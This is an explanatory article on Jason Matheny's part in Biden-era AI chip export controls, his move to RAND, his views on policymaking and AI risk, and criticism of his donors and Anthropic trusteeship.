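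Buchanan, who became the White House's special adviser on AI, gave his account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He said the work began with a small group who arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would determine progress in AI. He named Chhabra, McGuire, Khan, Teddy Collins and himself, but not Matheny. The omission is weak evidence against Matheny's involvement, because Buchanan was giving examples and remarked that most of the group had been guests on the podcast.

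Later in the interview, Buchanan recalled that once they had found the opportunity in chips, Matheny asked, "How many other things like this are out there?" and whether they could do the same for ten more technologies. Buchanan said the administration eventually did something similar with biology equipment, but that nothing else offered as much leverage as chips. His account suggests that Matheny was close to the chip work.

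A second article in The Wire China gives Matheny a larger part. It calls him "the go-to guy" for making sure the administration understood how advances in technology affected national security. That describes his general standing and is compatible with Chhabra having led the work on chips. Matheny's portfolio ran from pandemics to quantum computing, so he is unlikely to have handled the technical details and negotiations himself. He may well have helped win support for the controls among senior officials, but no source describes him doing so. His earlier contribution, founding and directing the think tank where Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan had developed their case, is much better documented.

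The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, a separate policy, provided about $52 billion, mainly to subsidise chip factories and research in the United States, through programmes that Congress had authorised but not funded in January 2021. The commission had also called for heavy public support for domestic chipmaking. Buchanan took no credit for the act and said that Chhabra and Khan deserved "tremendous credit" for their work on it. He described it as a supply-chain policy that made sense whether or not AI became very powerful. No source connects Matheny to the act by name.

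### The case for and against the controls

Estevez told The Wire China in June 2026 that the controls were meant to slow China down while the United States kept advancing. He expected AI to drive future military operations through autonomous weapons, faster command and better logistics, and he compared advanced chips to better radar. He thought the controls had worked, because China still could not make comparable chips and had to link together more of the weaker ones, spending more money and using more power. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to chips as a major constraint, according to June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

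By some measures, Chinese AI companies had nearly caught up despite the controls. Chhabra, who now leads national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, argued in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that China's progress should be compared with where it would be if it had the chips as well as its present talent and energy. This is a fair point, but nobody can observe that alternative, so Chinese progress alone cannot show whether the controls worked.

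Chip companies argue that America gains more by keeping China dependent on its technology, and that lost sales leave them less to spend on research. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent. Estevez replied that China had planned since 2015 to learn foreign technologies and then take over their markets, so its dependence would never have lasted. He gave the same answer to the claim that the controls spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. China's plan explains why it wanted to be self-sufficient, but the controls may still have sped up that effort, since a company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei.

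The critics have a stronger argument about enforcement. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the limits, and Commerce didn't ban them until October 2023. Buchanan said that officials should have used the 2023 measure of chip performance from the start, and acted earlier against high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, pointed out to him that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. Estevez had about 175 enforcement officers, too few to stop smuggling, though he doubted that smugglers could supply enough chips. He was more worried about Chinese companies renting restricted chips in data centres abroad.

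In 2022 officials justified the policy by emphasising that the chips could help China model nuclear weapons. Buchanan maintains that everything in that justification was true. Chhabra agreed that such uses were real, but said they were not on a scale that export controls would much affect. He added that the development of large AI models had been "a big focus" and that weapons were the easiest thing for people to understand. The public therefore heard relatively little about one of the main reasons for the policy.

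### The controls in 2026

The Biden administration kept adding to the controls until it left office. Its last major addition, the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, limited chip sales to most of the world. The second Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though Estevez noted that it had not been formally repealed.

Trump has also treated chips as part of trade negotiations. In August 2025 his administration lifted a ban on selling China two less powerful chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. It later allowed sales of the H200, which Estevez called "multiples better" than anything his rules had permitted. A speaker in a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called this a significant reversal of Biden's policy, because developing leading AI takes very large numbers of such chips.

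Blackwell chips, a more advanced Nvidia line, are still off limits to China under the administration's stated policy, according to the Hudson Institute testimony, which nevertheless included complaints of drift in policy and enforcement. The administration has also tightened some rules. In August 2025 it required Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to obtain individual licences before shipping equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries. It has also restricted advanced chip sales to Chinese companies operating outside mainland China, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation opinion article *Demystifying America’s Chips War With China*.

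### When the records open

Most of what is known about Matheny's part in these decisions comes from colleagues' recollections. The Presidential Records Act closes White House records to public requests for five years after a president leaves office, so Biden's records, including those of the NSC, open to requests on 20 January 2030. A departing president can keep some categories closed for up to 12 years, in Biden's case until January 2037. Confidential advice loses its protection after that, but papers that are still properly classified can stay closed longer. OSTP, however, counts as a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so researchers can already request records of Matheny's work there.

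## The move to RAND in 2022

On 7 June 2022 RAND (2022) announced that Matheny would become its sixth president and chief executive on 5 July. He succeeded Michael Rich, who had led the organisation since 2011. The search committee had considered about 200 people. Michael Leiter, who chaired RAND's trustees, called Matheny "a voracious consumer of RAND analysis for decades", including during his years in government.

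The exact date Matheny left the White House is uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) dates his service there from March 2021 to June 2022, but RAND's announcement on 7 June already said he had "recently led" White House technology policy. He had therefore probably left in the first days of June, or was about to leave when the announcement came out.

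RAND did not say why he left the government, and Matheny said only that it was an honour to join an organisation he had long admired. In August he told RAND that there was "no better place" to work on the world's most important problems. He later described how hard it was to think about the long term in the White House, but did not give that as his reason for leaving.

Two people eventually took over his White House posts. Steve Welby, a former chief technology officer of the Department of Defense, had become OSTP's deputy director for national security by April 2023, according to IEEE-USA (2023), part of the engineers' association that Welby had just finished running. OSTP (2023) still listed him in the post that October. It is unclear who, if anyone, did the job in the ten months after Matheny left.

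Chhabra later took Matheny's other two titles, deputy assistant to the president and NSC coordinator, apparently not until 2024. A conference biography from that year, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tarun Chhabra*, still gives his lower rank of special assistant and senior director. He had the new titles by 23 September 2024, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Tarun Chhabra*. The coordinator's title may have been vacant for two years, but Chhabra was running the NSC's technology work throughout, so the vacancy probably mattered less than it sounds. The larger change was that one person no longer worked in both offices.

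Matheny has stayed at RAND. RAND (2026) quoted him as its president in January, and he is listed first on its *Leadership* web page, which RAND last partly updated in July 2026.

### His priorities on arrival

Matheny named four priorities in his first summer at RAND. The first was technology that can do great harm and against which there is no good defence. Someone could make a new virus from scratch for $100,000, he said, while developing a vaccine cost more than $1 billion, and "we don't know how to fix that". He also wanted RAND to study the competition between democracies and autocracies, and the Americans left behind by economic growth, schools and health care. The fourth priority was "Truth Decay", RAND's name for the shrinking role of facts and analysis in public life.

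Matheny wanted RAND to study China as it had studied the Soviet Union during the Cold War, when its economists, linguists and political scientists knew that country better than anyone else in the United States. He told Schneider and Hauser (2023), in *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*, that by June 2023 RAND had about 30 China specialists, compared with nearly 100 Soviet specialists at the peak. One obstacle was a lack of money that RAND could spend as it liked. The government paid for plenty of military analysis but for much less work on how the Chinese bureaucracy makes decisions. Donors later provided some of the flexible funding RAND needed, and critics objected to where it came from.

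### What he said the White House had taught him

Matheny gave his fullest account of his time in the White House in the same June 2023 conversation, a two-hour interview for ChinaTalk. He admired his colleagues but thought deadlines largely determined what they worked on. If the President was due to meet an ambassador, the staff had to prepare him, however little the ambassador's country mattered to America's next fifty years. Matheny called this "the tyranny of the immediate" in *RAND's Matheny on the Science & Art of Public Policy*, the part of the interview published by Schneider.

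The pressure was worst at the NSC. OSTP had more room for long-range analysis, and its staff could think about AI safety, biosecurity, supply chains and how a rival might respond to an American move. People had proposed giving the NSC a unit for such work, but Matheny doubted that it would survive the daily demands and preferred to use the parts of the White House that had more time. This is a good argument for the double appointment he had held, though OSTP was a small office for the government's long-term thinking. Congress gave it $7.96 million for fiscal year 2023, according to *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023).

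He also thought officials ignored decades of research on judgment. They rarely put probabilities on their expectations, and they seldom held a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and works out why. They also rarely estimated, even roughly, how much one decision mattered compared with another. In public health he had learned that malaria bed nets could be 10,000 times more cost-effective than a new hospital, and he suspected that policy problems differed by as much or more. He thought officials neglected these methods because managers are often rewarded for decisions that look safe to their superiors, whether or not those decisions are better.

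One of his remedies was a permanent team that would immerse itself in Chinese media and try to predict how the Politburo would react to American policies. The commission's proposed war games with allies had a similar purpose, but Matheny's team would have worked continuously and covered policy as well as combat. He said the idea was "at least worth testing".

Matheny gave the chip controls of October 2022 as his example of the government handling a complicated technology policy well. When Schneider said he assumed Matheny had been involved, Matheny described the team's work without singling out his own part. He said the team knew the technical details of chips and could call on experts from the national laboratories. CSET and other think tanks had already done some of the analysis, which mattered because White House staff had so little time for it. The heads of many agencies then had to agree.

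Matheny was less confident about how governments would cope with the speed of AI. He said people tend to expect steady change, and at the start of a pandemic they think they have weeks when they have days. He expected the same mistake with AI. He was struck that most of the leading researchers had signed a 2023 statement describing AI as an extinction risk, but noted that they disagreed about when the danger would come and what form it would take. He therefore favoured measures that would help in many possible futures, such as safety testing, better security at laboratories, and caution about releasing models openly, since a developer cannot take back a release.

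### His proposals of 2023 and the commission's

Matheny testified to Congress several times in 2023, including to a Senate committee on 8 March and a House committee on 22 June. In an interview that year with the United States Studies Centre, a research institute at the University of Sydney, he explained two of the proposals he made to the Senate.

The first was to control who could use the computing power needed to train large AI models. Only a few companies, in a few democracies, made the chips or owned the big data centres. Cloud companies could therefore check who their customers were, as banks do, and what they were computing, so that they could stop someone training a cyberweapon without stopping someone designing a medicine. The commission's version had covered only exporters who sold advanced chips. Matheny would have extended the checks to people who rented chips, which closes an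 obvious gap. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, said in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that by 2026 there were reports of Chinese companies training models in rented data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Checking what customers were computing would be the difficult part, because a cloud company would have to learn a good deal about their work to tell a medicine from a weapon.

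In the same interview, Matheny predicted that Chinese censorship would make it very difficult for Chinese developers to work at the state of the art, because nobody can fully control what a language model writes. That prediction has not held up well. Chhabra, by then at Anthropic, told the Freeman Spogli Institute that Chinese models were six to nine months behind the best American ones, although he thought the gap was that small largely because Chinese developers copied the outputs of American models.

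His second proposal concerned technical standards for AI that the national security agencies could use. He largely agreed with the commission, which had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and keep them up to date. Matheny wanted privacy, security and safety built into international standards from the start. He also complained that the institute sometimes could not pay for its staff to travel to the meetings where countries negotiate these standards, or sent one expert when it needed three.

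He differed more from the commission on research. Its plan to vastly increase funding had included work on more general AI, with no warning about the risks. In 2023 Matheny told Schneider that a "moonshot for AI capability" could do more harm than good unless the country first had a deep foundation in AI safety and security. He wanted major investment in both fields and in biosecurity. He did not say whether he already thought so in 2021. He may have, given his long interest in catastrophic risks, or the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 may have changed his mind.

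### The criticism of donors and appointments

Matheny's career has drawn criticism because the same donors supported two of the organisations he led. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Critics argue that the foundation funded think tanks whose staff then joined or advised the government and promoted policies that suited the AI companies.

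| Years | Recipient | Amount from Open Philanthropy | Matheny's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | CSET | $97 million | Director of CSET until March 2021, then in the White House |
| 2023 | RAND | $16 million | President of RAND |
| 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | President of RAND |

Only the CSET money and the 2021 appointments date from Matheny's time on the commission and in the White House. The Washington Examiner obtained documents showing that Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and similar bodies. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to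 hire AI experts. OSTP had long relied on borrowed staff, and Blevins, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, listed their possible conflicts of interest as an issue for Congress to consider.

The repayments weaken the suggestion that donors were paying Buchanan to make policy. Matheny was discussing export controls publicly in August 2020, months before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, which also counts against the idea that Matheny's circle supported chip controls to help the company. The critics' better argument, which the Washington Examiner also makes, is that donors can support people who already agree with them, and those people's ideas then reach the government more often than others do. This applies to the chip controls, whatever their merits, because nearly all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy.

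Everything else in the dispute came after Matheny had left the government. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at his discretion. He divided it among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The foundation had already supported RAND that April. Its gifts for 2023 totalled less than 5 per cent of RAND's annual revenue of more than $350 million, but they were more important than that share suggests, because government sponsors choose the questions for most of RAND's work and Matheny credited foundations with much of the money that came with fewer conditions.

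In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to write Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. It said they had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on section 4, which required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards and companies working on the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. A RAND spokesperson said only that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts appear in a hostile letter to Matheny from Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. Alstott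 had worked with Matheny at OSTP and the NSC before both moved to RAND.

RAND's and Politico's descriptions are similar, since a recommendation can include draft wording. RAND clearly had some part in the order, and advising the government is its main business. Cruz went further, treating the order as a favour to big AI companies and linking it to an alleged campaign to censor Americans. The order's overlap with Alstott's testimony supports neither claim.

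Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, that it supported RAND because it was "impressed with Matheny's past work" at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. The page does not discuss the executive order. Before Politico's report appeared, Matheny had defended RAND's independence in general terms, telling Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* that a sponsor owns the question but "we own the results". That rule is reasonable for commissioned research but less useful for a gift that RAND's president can spend as he chooses, because the donor's main decision is whether to trust him.

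The most direct conflict of interest involved Anthropic. In late 2023 Matheny was one of five members of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of its directors and eventually a majority. He was helping to oversee an AI company while his staff advised the White House on rules for such companies. The trustees had no financial stake in Anthropic, and his term was due to end on 31 December 2023, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. Cruz still described him as a trustee in September 2024, which was probably out of date. Having no financial stake removed the motive of personal profit, but Matheny still had a duty to one of the companies the order would regulate.
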